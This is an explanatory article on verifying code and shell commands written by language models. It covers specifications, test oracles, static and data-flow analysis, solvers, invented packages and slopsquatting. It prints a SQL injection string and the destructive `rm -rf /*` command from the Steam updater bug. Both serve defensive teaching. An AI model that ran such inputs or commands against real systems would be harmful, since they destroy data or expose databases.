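# Checking code and shell commands written by language models

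## What it means to check generated code and commands

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large collections of text, which include a great deal of code, so it can also write programs. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the model returns a function, a script or a series of commands. In products called coding agents, the model also runs what it has written, reads the result and continues from there, sometimes for hours. Checking means finding out whether the code or commands are correct. Most of the methods are older than language models. Programmers developed tests, automatic analysis, mathematical proof and code review to check code written by people.

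### Three questions about a program

Asking whether code is "right" can mean asking whether it runs, whether it meets a stated specification, or whether it does what the person wanted. It is easy to answer one of these questions and believe one has answered another. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, has a small example that shows all three, a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers.

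For this request, a model will typically write a single line of Python that keeps the first copy of every number, so the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. But the request could also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, and someone who meant that would expect 1, 3, 4. The code runs without an error in both cases, so a successful run doesn't show whether the code does what the person meant.

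A machine can find this error only after somebody has written a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. In words, Lahiri's specification for the stricter reading is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. The one-line function violates the first condition because its result contains the 2.

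Even this statement does not fix the order of the result, and a program that returned 1, 1, 3, 4 would satisfy it, though hardly anybody would want that. So a program can meet its specification without doing what the user wanted. Sometimes the specification is wrong and the code does the sensible thing anyway. Only the person who made the request can settle whether a specification matches what they wanted, and Lahiri regards this as the central bottleneck.

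Specifications also tend to cover results and leave out qualities that the person would have asked for if the subject had come up. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, likewise argues that passing tests is weak evidence that code is readable, efficient or secure.

### Oracles, missed faults and false alarms

Checking also requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. It can be an expected value, a property, a second program or a person. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it should return "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. An oracle could store that answer, or it could check a property, such as that every year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. The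 property is easy to check and applies to any year, but it would miss a wrong "true" for 1900, which is divisible by 4. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend a check's verdict. Two checks can look identical even though one encodes a written requirement and the other only what a model learned in training. Their claim that a check's source limits how much its verdict can be trusted is conceptual and not backed by measured error rates, but asking what supports a verdict is still useful when every check passes.

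A check can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. It misses a fault when it passes code that contains an error. For example, tests on the years 2023 and 2024 will pass a leap-year function that only looks at divisibility by 4. It raises a false alarm when it warns about or rejects correct code. For example, a test that requires the answer 1, 3, 4 in that order will reject a program that returns 4, 3, 1, even when the user doesn't care about the order.

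A sound analysis never misses a fault of the kind it covers, but it usually raises false alarms. For example, an analysis for division by zero is sound if it flags every division whose divisor it cannot show is nonzero. Many of those divisions will be harmless. Soundness applies only to the kind of fault covered, so the same analysis may not help determine whether the program divides the right numbers.

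Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, explains in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Rice's theorem rules out a general analysis that catches every fault and never raises a false alarm, for all sufficiently interesting properties of programs. A tool can trivially catch every fault by rejecting every program, or avoid false alarms by accepting every program. Meyer prefers false alarms to missed errors because missed errors do more damage, but he adds that the choice is limited in practice because people abandon a tool that floods them with irrelevant warnings. He calls a tool "sound" when it finds every violation and "complete" when it raises no false alarms, while the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University uses the two terms the other way around.

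### Why shell commands differ from ordinary functions

The shell is the command interpreter of Linux, macOS and other Unix-based systems. Users type commands into it to start programs or move files, and they can combine commands, variables and loops into a reusable script. *ShellVis* (2026), a paper on a programming tool for such scripts, found no formal study of why they are hard to write. It instead cites a panel at a 2021 workshop, whose members blamed opaque syntax, poor visibility of the shell's state, and dangerous, irreversible operations.

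The function that removes duplicates takes a list and returns a list. Whoever runs it can look at the output, and even if the output is wrong, nothing else has changed. The command `rm`, which deletes files, normally prints nothing when it succeeds. Its result is an effect, which is a change a program makes outside itself, such as a deleted file or a sent request. An oracle for a command therefore has to compare the machine before and after the command runs, including its files and running processes. If the command contacts a remote service, part of the result is on somebody else's computer.

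What a command does also depends on the state of the machine when it runs. In 2015 a fault in the updater for Steam, Valve's game platform, deleted entire file systems. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues analyze the script in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. Near its beginning, the script finds the folder it is in and stores the path in a variable called STEAMROOT. More than 340 lines later, it runs `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to empty that folder before a new installation. If a user started the script from inside its own folder, without typing a path, the early step failed and STEAMROOT stayed empty. The shell carried on, and the later command became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete. The script worked as intended when started with its full path, so a trial run could easily have gone well.

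ShellCheck, the standard tool for finding suspicious patterns in shell scripts, makes both kinds of error on variants of this example. Version 0.11.0 warns about the original deletion. Moving the slash from the deletion command to the line that sets STEAMROOT removes the warning but not the danger, so ShellCheck misses a fault. If the script is instead changed to skip the deletion whenever STEAMROOT is empty, the danger is gone, but ShellCheck still gives the warning, which is now a false alarm.

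Reading a shell script is also a weaker check than reading a self-contained function, because a script does most of its work by calling external commands. These are separate programs whose code does not appear in the script, and almost any of them can fail.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, describe everyday shell use as a cycle of writing a command, running it, inspecting what it did, and, if it went wrong, reverting and trying again. This cycle depends on being able to revert, but a deleted file may have no copy, and a request to a remote service is hard to undo. Their own design for undoing effects covers only the local machine. A script also has to work correctly on later runs, when its inputs and environment may differ, and usually nobody has written down precisely what correct behavior would be.

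### What changes when a model is the author

People make all of these mistakes too, but when a model writes the code, there is far more of it to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. The figure is self-reported and counts lines, which Anthropic calls an imperfect measure. It also comes from a laboratory whose staff use their own product, so it doesn't show how much code models write at the average software firm. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck there, as one would expect when code is written faster but people still read it at the same speed.

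The errors are also harder to see. Generated code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests. Lahiri calls it "plausible by construction", as opposed to correct by construction. Fluent code lacks the clumsiness that can warn a reviewer that its author may not have understood the task. In the survey behind Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the most common frustration was with AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite".

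When the same model writes both the code and its tests, it can misread the request the same way in both, and the tests will pass. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis found in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) that tests a model writes from faulty code can record the fault as the expected behaviour. Researchers have so far studied how models can check code more than how to check the code models write. Of the 50 papers reviewed in *A dual perspective review on large language models and code verification* (2025), 41 concern using models to check code, six concern checking model-written code, and three do both. Most of the 50 date from 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have shifted since.

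A user who describes a task to a model is further from the command's logic than someone who writes the command. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a request to delete all log files in a directory called /logs. Someone typing the command by hand has to decide whether to include subfolders, what counts as a log file and what to do about hidden files. A user who only describes the task can leave these decisions to the model, and may learn what it chose only when files are missing. A script may also leave files in a folder where a user who never traced its steps has no reason to look.

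There is some evidence that this distance is common. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports on a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 software professionals in the United States and Europe. About 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote, and 58% said they understand only the general idea of generated code without following every detail. The answers are self-reported, and nobody tested what the respondents understood.

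### What each method can establish

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can check lines that a trial run would never execute. Some other methods run the code, preferably in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Tests run it on a finite number of chosen inputs. Assertions left in the finished program check every real execution, but they detect a violation only when it occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs, but it requires a specification in formal notation and a verifier, a program that mechanically checks whether code meets the specification.

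One can also check code without expected answers by running several programs on the same input and treating any disagreement as a possible fault. Agreement is stronger evidence when the programs are more independent. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference program first, followed by a comparison among existing programs, and then a consensus among programs from one model. For example, five programs from the same model may all keep one copy of each duplicate, but this agreement shows only which interpretation of the task the model tends to implement.

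| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | That the code contains certain kinds of fault or, if the analysis is sound, that it is free of them | That the code does the task; what external commands will do, unless the tool has a description of them |
| Sandboxed run | What the code did on this run, from this starting state, including the files it changed | What it will do with other inputs or on another machine; how a remote service would have responded, if the sandbox blocks the call |
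| Tests | That the results were right, according to the oracle, on the inputs tried | That results are right on other inputs; qualities that the tests do not measure, such as security or readability |
| Comparison of several programs | That the programs disagree on some input, so that at least one is wrong or the request allows more than one answer | That an answer is right because all the programs give it |
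| Proof | That the code meets its formal specification for every input the specification covers | That the specification says what the person wanted; how parts of the system outside the proof behave |
| Human review | Whether the code and its specification fit the intention, if the reviewer knows what the intention was | That no subtle fault remains, above all when there is more code than the reviewer can read closely |

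## Writing down what the code should do

The earlier request from Gyawali and colleagues to delete all log files in /logs left open whether to include subfolders, whether to include hidden files such as `.system.log`, and what counts as a log file. A server administrator could add more questions. Programs often rename old logs to something like `system.log.1`, which no longer ends in ".log". Another program may still be writing to one of the files, or an entry may be a link to a file stored somewhere else.

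A model could reasonably write either of two commands here. `rm /logs/*.log` deletes files in `/logs` whose names end in ".log", but normally skips hidden files and subfolders. `find /logs -name '*.log' -delete` also deletes matching files that are hidden or in subfolders. Neither deletes `system.log.1`. No check can show which command is correct until somebody has written down which of these files should be deleted.

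A first attempt might be "Afterwards, no file in /logs or its subfolders has a name ending in .log." This settles all three decisions, but a command that deleted everything in /logs would satisfy it. The specification needs a second sentence to rule out any other deletions. People rarely think to include this because it is obvious to them.

### From examples to full formal specifications

Specifications range from a few examples to a complete description in a logical language. More complete and formal specifications can rule out more wrong programs, but they take more work to write and more training to read.

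An input-output example for the log request could list the files in a small folder before and after the command runs. The folder might start with `app.log`, `notes.txt` and `old/app.log` and end with only `notes.txt`. This example takes a minute to write and anyone can read it, but it covers only the files it lists, so it leaves open what should happen to `system.log.1`.

A property is a statement that must hold for every input, for example that the code deletes only files whose names end in ".log". It also covers folders that nobody thought to write a test for. A property is usually still one readable sentence, but finding one takes more thought than working out the correct result for a single input.

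A type restricts the values that a variable can hold. Ordinary types, such as "list of whole numbers", take little effort to use and are easy to read. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers tell models what they want, describes two stronger kinds. A refinement type adds a condition, such as "whole number greater than zero". A dependent type can refer to other values, so the type of a matrix multiplication can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. The compiler rejects any program that breaks the rule before the program can run. The two stronger kinds work only in languages that support them, and the reader must know the language. They are little help with /logs, because the shell treats almost everything as text.

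A contract states what must be true before a component runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) gives a contract for a Java method that adds 2 to a number `num` `t` times. The postcondition is one line, which states that the result equals `num + 2*t`. The precondition takes three lines, which require that neither input is negative and that the result fits into a Java integer. The postcondition is easy to read, but whoever writes the contract has to remember that integers have a maximum size. A verifier needs three more lines describing the loop to prove that the method meets the contract.

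A full formal specification describes all of the required behaviour in logical notation. Programmers can write one in a language such as Dafny, which comes with its own verifier. This kind of specification takes the most work. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real application, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) also says that the effort of writing specifications is a basic limit on the use of formal verification. Formal specifications are also hard to read, and even experts overlook gaps in them.

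### Too weak and too strong

Formal notation doesn't make a specification complete. Suppose the request is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification is "the output is in order". *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The property test for sorting in *The Specification Spectrum* has the same gap, since it only compares neighbouring elements of the result.

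Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list, but a program could still return a list of zeros. The specification can prevent this by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both.

A specification is too weak if it accepts a wrong result and too strong if it rejects a correct one. For sorting, "every number is larger than the one before it" is too strong because it rejects [1, 2, 2], the correct output for the input [2, 1, 2].

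Both faults can be found by running the specification on results whose status is already known. For the input 3, 1, 2 the right answer is 1, 2, 3. Five deliberately wrong answers are the empty list; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3, 4; 1, 1, 3; and 3, 1, 2. Four candidate specifications then do as follows:

| Specification | Accepts 1, 2, 3 for input 3, 1, 2 | Accepts 1, 2, 2 for input 2, 1, 2 | Wrong answers rejected |
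|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| In order, same length as the input | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| In order, rearrangement of the input | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Each number larger than the last, rearrangement of the input | Yes | No | 5 of 5 |

The scores in the last column depend on the choice of wrong answers. If all five answers had been out of order, the weakest specification would have scored 5 of 5.

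*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automates this method for Dafny. User-intent formalization means translating an informal request into a specification that a machine can check. For each test, the tool first uses the verifier to confirm that the specification accepts the correct output. It then changes that output in up to five ways, for example by dropping a list element or turning "true" into "false". The score is the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The method doesn't require a program, so it can be used before anybody writes the code.

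Lahiri applied the tool to 64 of 153 existing specifications, many of them written by GPT-4. Its scores mostly agreed with human reviewers' labels, but it also found mistakes in the labels. Reviewers had labelled one specification, for finding the elements that two lists share, as strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without repeats. It scored only 0.6 because it did not require the result to include every shared element. For two lists that share 4 and 5, it accepted a result containing only 4. The known-right answers can also be wrong. In the same collection, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

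Preconditions can also be too strong or too weak, but with the opposite consequences. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the precondition requires the list to be strictly increasing, it excludes valid lists with repeated numbers, and the code no longer has to work on them. If it doesn't mention sorting at all, a correct program may fail verification because it relies on an order that the precondition doesn't guarantee. The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary for specifications, as they do for tools. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects a right result, while Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it never accepts a wrong one.

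### How well models write specifications

Early results were poor. Le-Cong and colleagues built FormalBench, a collection of 700 Java programs and 6,219 rewritten variants that behave the same way. Models had to write a specification for each program, and a verifier checked whether the program met it. With a plain prompt, even the best models succeeded on only about 11% of the 700 programs, and the best result with any prompt was 16.6%. Loops caused many of the failures. To measure how strong the specifications were, the researchers planted faults in the programs and counted how many of the faulty versions violated the specification. This score means little without the success rate, because CodeLlama scored 100% on strength but succeeded on only 0.1% of the programs, or about one.

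The models in that study are now old. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports 37.6% on FormalBench for the best configuration of the same prompts, compared with 66.9% for Houdini, a technique from 2001. Houdini starts with candidate statements and weakens them until the verifier accepts what is left, so its success rate doesn't show that the surviving statements are useful. Some specifications that pass the verifier have no postcondition. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with rewards both for passing the verifier and for doing well on tests of the specifications' strength. The model improved on both measures compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

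FormalBench starts from code, so it measures whether a model can describe what a program does. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models can turn a request into a specification. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and had models write specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They then ran each specification on correct and incorrect results, including inputs that competitors had written to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, the other leading models between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-source models at most 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. These figures probably overstate how well models would handle everyday requests, most of which do not state valid inputs and required outputs as carefully as competition problems do.

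Results also depend on the language. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a notation for describing how systems with many interacting parts behave. With the best of four prompting strategies, 8.6% of runs passed an automatic check. No runs passed with the other three, but missing modules and conflicting directories caused those failures, so they may be weak evidence of how well the models understood the task.

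### A specification the user can confirm

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system meant to make formal specifications readable for people who can't program. It checks programs for Ansible, a tool that configures remote computers. The specification is a "formal query" in restricted English, such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The user confirms that the query describes what they want. Astrogator then simulates the generated program, with unknowns in place of concrete values, and checks whether the program would change the machine as the query describes.

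The word "remote" in that query makes clear where the file is copied from and to. The plain request, "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", could mean copying within the remote machine, to it, or from it. The intended meaning was copying within the remote machine, but all six models tested wrote only code that copies the file to it. The query language also leaves out details that users could not be expected to check. A user writes "install numpy", and a hand-built database supplies the package name, which is `python3-numpy` on the Debian operating system.

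For the evaluation, six models each wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in total. Only 334 passed the evaluation's tests. When the task was to delete a directory, 56 of 60 programs were correct, but only 7 of 60 were correct when the task was to delete just the directory's contents. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

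Most of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted would have worked under some extra assumption. For example, 49 programs were supposed to copy a file within the remote machine but copied it from the controlling computer instead, which works if both computers hold the same file. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that a user can reject them. Another seven incorrect programs did something the user hadn't asked for, such as restarting the machine unnecessarily.

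These are good results for checking a program against a correct query. They don't show that people can recognise an incorrect query, because the researchers wrote all the queries by hand and did not test whether users could confirm them. The researchers also say that nobody should trust a query written by a model until a user has checked it. Astrogator does not support shell commands, and most of the six models were small even for 2025.

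### Asking about cases where programs disagree

A user may find it easier to judge a concrete case than to read a specification. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, has a model write several programs for the same request, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output to accept or reject. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, the user might see the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

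For the log request, the two commands from the beginning of this section would give different results on any folder that contains `old/app.log`. The question would then be whether to delete that file, which someone could answer without knowing `find`.

In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), users answer multiple-choice questions about general behaviour. The method groups candidate programs by what they do, so any answer rules out many at once. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes keeping the input that revealed the disagreement as a lasting record of the user's decision. An earlier system, ClarifyGPT, used such inputs to decide when to ask a question and then threw them away.

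These methods find an ambiguity only if the candidate programs disagree. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file, and all six interpreted the request the same way, so comparing their programs would not have shown that it was unclear which computer the file was on. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

### When the specification repeats the mistake

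A specification can repeat a model's misreading of the request, just as tests can. Lahiri found in 2024 that GPT-4, given the request to remove duplicates, had written a specification for keeping one copy of each number, although the task was to remove every number that occurs more than once.

A model that can see the code may also copy the code's errors. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a request and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a specification that is true to the request, but each model wrote specifications that the researchers could classify as true to the request for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

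With specifications from GPT-5.5, 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed verification. Only 126 of the 500 correct programs passed, so about one in five of the programs that passed was wrong. In 27 of the 33 cases the specification repeated the program's error, and in the other six it was merely too weak. This classification was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models may be capable of better results.

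One response is to work out the intended behaviour before looking at the code. Wang and colleagues tried this, and it barely helped. Across the three models, the number of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair, with feedback from the verifier and a second model as judge, raised the number to 799, or 29% of all attempts.

Amster and colleagues instead separate reading the specification from judging it. In claimcheck, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, so the request cannot influence the translation. A second model compares the translation with the request. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements, about a third of which they had rewritten without changing the meaning, so that a model could not score well just by noticing edits. They scored each method by averaging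 the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. For Dafny, a single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, and claimcheck scored 93.1%. Better instructions alone brought the single model to 88.9%, so the separation accounts for less than half of the gain. For Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, claimcheck caught fewer faulty statements than the better-instructed single model but scored higher because it rejected fewer faithful ones.

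Running the specification on known results gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading, although somebody still has to know which results are right. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalization as one that admits exactly the behaviour the user intends, and no automatic check can establish that. If a model wrongly takes the log request to include subfolders, its command, specification and English translation can all agree. The user can still catch the error in a list of the files to be deleted, if the sample folder has a log file in a subfolder.

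## Analysing generated source code without running it

Some faults are visible in the text of a program, so a tool can find them before the program has had a chance to do damage. Suppose a model writes this Python function for a website, to look up a user by the name that a visitor types into a search box:

```python
def find_user(db, request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
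    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The third line builds a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, by joining pieces of text. This works for a name like Ada, but a visitor could also type `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command and makes its condition true for every row, so the function returns the whole table. Programmers call this fault SQL injection.

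### Parsers, compilers and type checkers

A parser checks whether the text follows the language's grammar, for example whether every bracket closes. A compiler for a language like C++ also checks that every name refers to something and that operations receive values of a suitable type. Python checks much less of this before running the code, so a call to a function that doesn't exist fails only when that line runs.

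Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright fill part of this gap. They use annotations in the code and descriptions of libraries to work out what kind of value each expression produces, then check that the next operation accepts it. In `find_user`, both `name` and `query` are text and `execute` accepts text, so the function passes the check.

Type rules can also restrict a model while it writes. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), the model can only choose text that could still lead to a well-typed program. This cut compilation errors in TypeScript by more than half. However, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) points out that the implementation doesn't support imports, type inference or user-defined types, all of which are common in real projects.

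### Invented packages and misused libraries

Models sometimes call library functions that don't exist, or pass arguments that a real function doesn't have. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found these errors in 8.1% to 40% of responses to Python tasks that need libraries. The six models tested are old or small, so current rates may be lower. Static analysis tools caught between 14% and 85% of these errors, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

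The researchers also inspected 600 of these failures by hand and judged that static analysis could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the tasks. It can't catch some failures because the library's type descriptions are vague. For example, the function `np.random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its type description omits this requirement, so a type checker will accept a list of pairs.

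Checking whether a whole package exists is easier, because public registries list all the packages they host. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 responses from five recent models and checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were for packages that did not exist, and all five models produced the same 104 nonexistent names.

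In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a language model invented and waits for somebody to install the package. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

A lookup can raise false alarms because the name in an import statement may differ from the package's name. For example, programs import `yaml` from the PyYAML package. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such correct imports as inventions. Removing these false alarms was the largest of several corrections that together lowered every model's invention rate by about a fifth.

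A lookup also misses packages that exist but are the wrong ones. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to flag 179 suspicious package names in model output, and about half were on PyPI. One was `pil`, although the well-known image library is called Pillow. The classifier relied on suspicious metadata, so some of these packages may be harmless. One flagged name, `taskgraph`, belongs to a Mozilla project.

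Mistakes inside real packages may be more common than invented packages when a library changes quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 generated files that used frameworks such as LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. They found 228 import errors across 84 of the files. In the largest group, 93 errors, the code tried to import a real component from the wrong part of the library, often because the component had moved. Only 28 errors involved invented names, and some of those were for nonexistent parts of real packages, such as `OpenAIGym` in `openai`.

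A registry lookup would miss most of these errors. Catching them requires comparing the code with the library version it will run with. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that gives the model current documentation and then validates the result. It reduced library-related errors by 38% to 55%, depending on the model.

### Linters

A linter checks code for patterns that often accompany mistakes or poor style, such as an unused variable. Some linters have a rule against building SQL commands by joining text, and would flag `find_user`. The same rule can raise a false alarm when all the joined text is fixed in the program, so visitors cannot change it.

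Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran the linter Pylint and two other tools, SonarQube and Radon, on 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. The programs were answers to problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Most findings concerned style, and the number of findings varied widely between models. Among correct solutions to hard problems, OpenAI's o3 averaged 9.7 Pylint findings per program and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 59.4.

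The number of findings in a program depends partly on its length. Correct programs by Qwen3-235B averaged 5.2 findings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8. SonarQube found almost no security problems, but this is weak evidence that the models write secure code, because contest solutions rarely use databases, networks or passwords. Pylint's warnings and errors also overlapped strongly between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed, so a short list of warnings is little evidence that a program is correct.

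### Following untrusted input to a dangerous call

Data-flow analysis tracks values through a program. To look for injection faults, a tool needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, which are calls that are dangerous with untrusted data. It also needs a list of operations that make the data safe. For `find_user`, the analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Line 2 reads from `request.args`, which is a source, so the tool marks `name` as untrusted.
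2. Line 3 joins `name` to other text. The result contains untrusted data, so the tool marks `query` as well.
3. Line 4 passes `query` to `db.execute`, which is a sink. Nothing on the way has made the data safe, so the tool gives a warning and shows the path from line 2 to line 4.

The usual repair is to send the command and the name to the database separately:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
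```

The database now treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. The variable `name` is still untrusted, but it no longer reaches the part of the call that the database runs as a command, so the warning disappears.

The result depends on the lists. The tool misses the fault if the project reads visitors' input through a helper function that the tool can't analyse and that isn't on the list of sources. It raises a false alarm if the original code first checks `name` against a list of permitted names and the tool doesn't recognise that this check makes the data safe.

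### Asking a solver for a bad input

Tracking where a value goes doesn't show how large it can get. In C, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves memory for `n` whole numbers, usually of four bytes each. If the multiplication uses 32 bits, any product of 2^32 or more wraps around to a smaller number.

Symbolic execution treats `n` as an unknown and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check whether the product 4 × `n` can be smaller than `n`. One such value is `n` = 2^30 + 1. The product is then 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers and will write past the end of the reserved memory.

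Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used the solver Z3 in this way. They gave each of seven models 500 prompts on security-sensitive tasks and reported faults in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. This figure covers Python, C and C++, and includes faults that their tool, COBALT, found only by matching patterns. Z3 supplied a concrete bad input for 1,055 findings.

They also reported that, on a separate set of 50 prompts, six common analysers together caught two of the 90 faults that Z3 had confirmed, missing 97.8%. CodeQL, a widely used data-flow tool, found none. This makes sense for overflows, because CodeQL tracks where data goes and doesn't calculate how large a product can become.

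Blain and Noiseux call these faults proven, but the proofs hold only under the assumptions in the formulas. The formula for the memory example assumes 32-bit multiplication and places no limit on `n`. Most current computers use 64 bits for this multiplication, so the product for the `n` above would not wrap around. A caller may also limit `n` elsewhere in the program. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, and they confirmed only six of seven selected findings by running the code. The study shows that pattern matching and data-flow analysis are poor at finding arithmetic faults, but 55.8% is not a reliable estimate of how much generated code is exploitable.

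A bounded model checker copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, translates the whole program into a formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that causes a fault such as an overflow or a read outside an array. If the solver finds none, this rules out those faults only for runs in which no loop exceeds the fixed number of repetitions. A deductive proof can cover any number of repetitions but needs a description of what each loop does.

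### The same C++ programs under different tools

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of check on the same code. They collected 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote the rest.

Besides ordinary tests, the researchers used the static tools cppcheck and clang-tidy, the bounded model checker ESBMC, and sanitizers. Sanitizers add checks at compile time that report memory errors and undefined arithmetic while the program runs.

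| Tool | Share of models' programs flagged | Share of human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers, of programs that compiled | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC, of programs with a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Using sanitizers, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a violation were about twice as high for the models' programs as for the human ones, after adjusting for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed. Writing past the end of a block of memory was about ten times as frequent in the models' programs, and integer overflow about eight times as frequent. Someone who used only the static tools would conclude that the models' code was at least as safe as the human code.

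ESBMC found a fault in one of Gemma's programs that everything else missed. The program reads a number `n` and computes `n - 1`, which overflows if `n` is the smallest integer that C++ can store. No public test used that value. Integer overflow accounted for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs that ESBMC flagged. But ESBMC treats any input as possible, including inputs that the task rules out, so a fault of this kind may never occur in practice. A missing precondition can therefore cause a false alarm even when ESBMC's analysis of the code is correct.

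ESBMC also missed faults. Another of Gemma's programs counts the passes through a loop, and for large inputs the count exceeds the largest value its variable can hold. The sanitizers reported this overflow on three of eight tests. ESBMC had copied the loop only ten times and found nothing wrong.

Of the 657 programs that the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC flagged only 120. For most of the others it reached no verdict, because it ran out of time or could not read the code. At first it failed to read more than half of all the programs, mainly because of one header file that most of the human programs include. The researchers replaced that header and made two other small edits, but ESBMC still gave a verdict on only 39.9% of programs. Its comparison between human and generated code is therefore much weaker evidence than the sanitizers' result. The sanitizers' result is also limited, because it covers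 only short contest programs, three models and the test inputs.

### Clean code that does the wrong thing

Suppose the request behind `find_user` was to return only active accounts. With the database call repaired, the function parses, has correct types and is safe from injection, but it still returns deactivated accounts. None of the checks above will flag this, because they have no specification to compare the code with. A bounded model checker could check the function against this requirement if somebody wrote it as a condition in the code.

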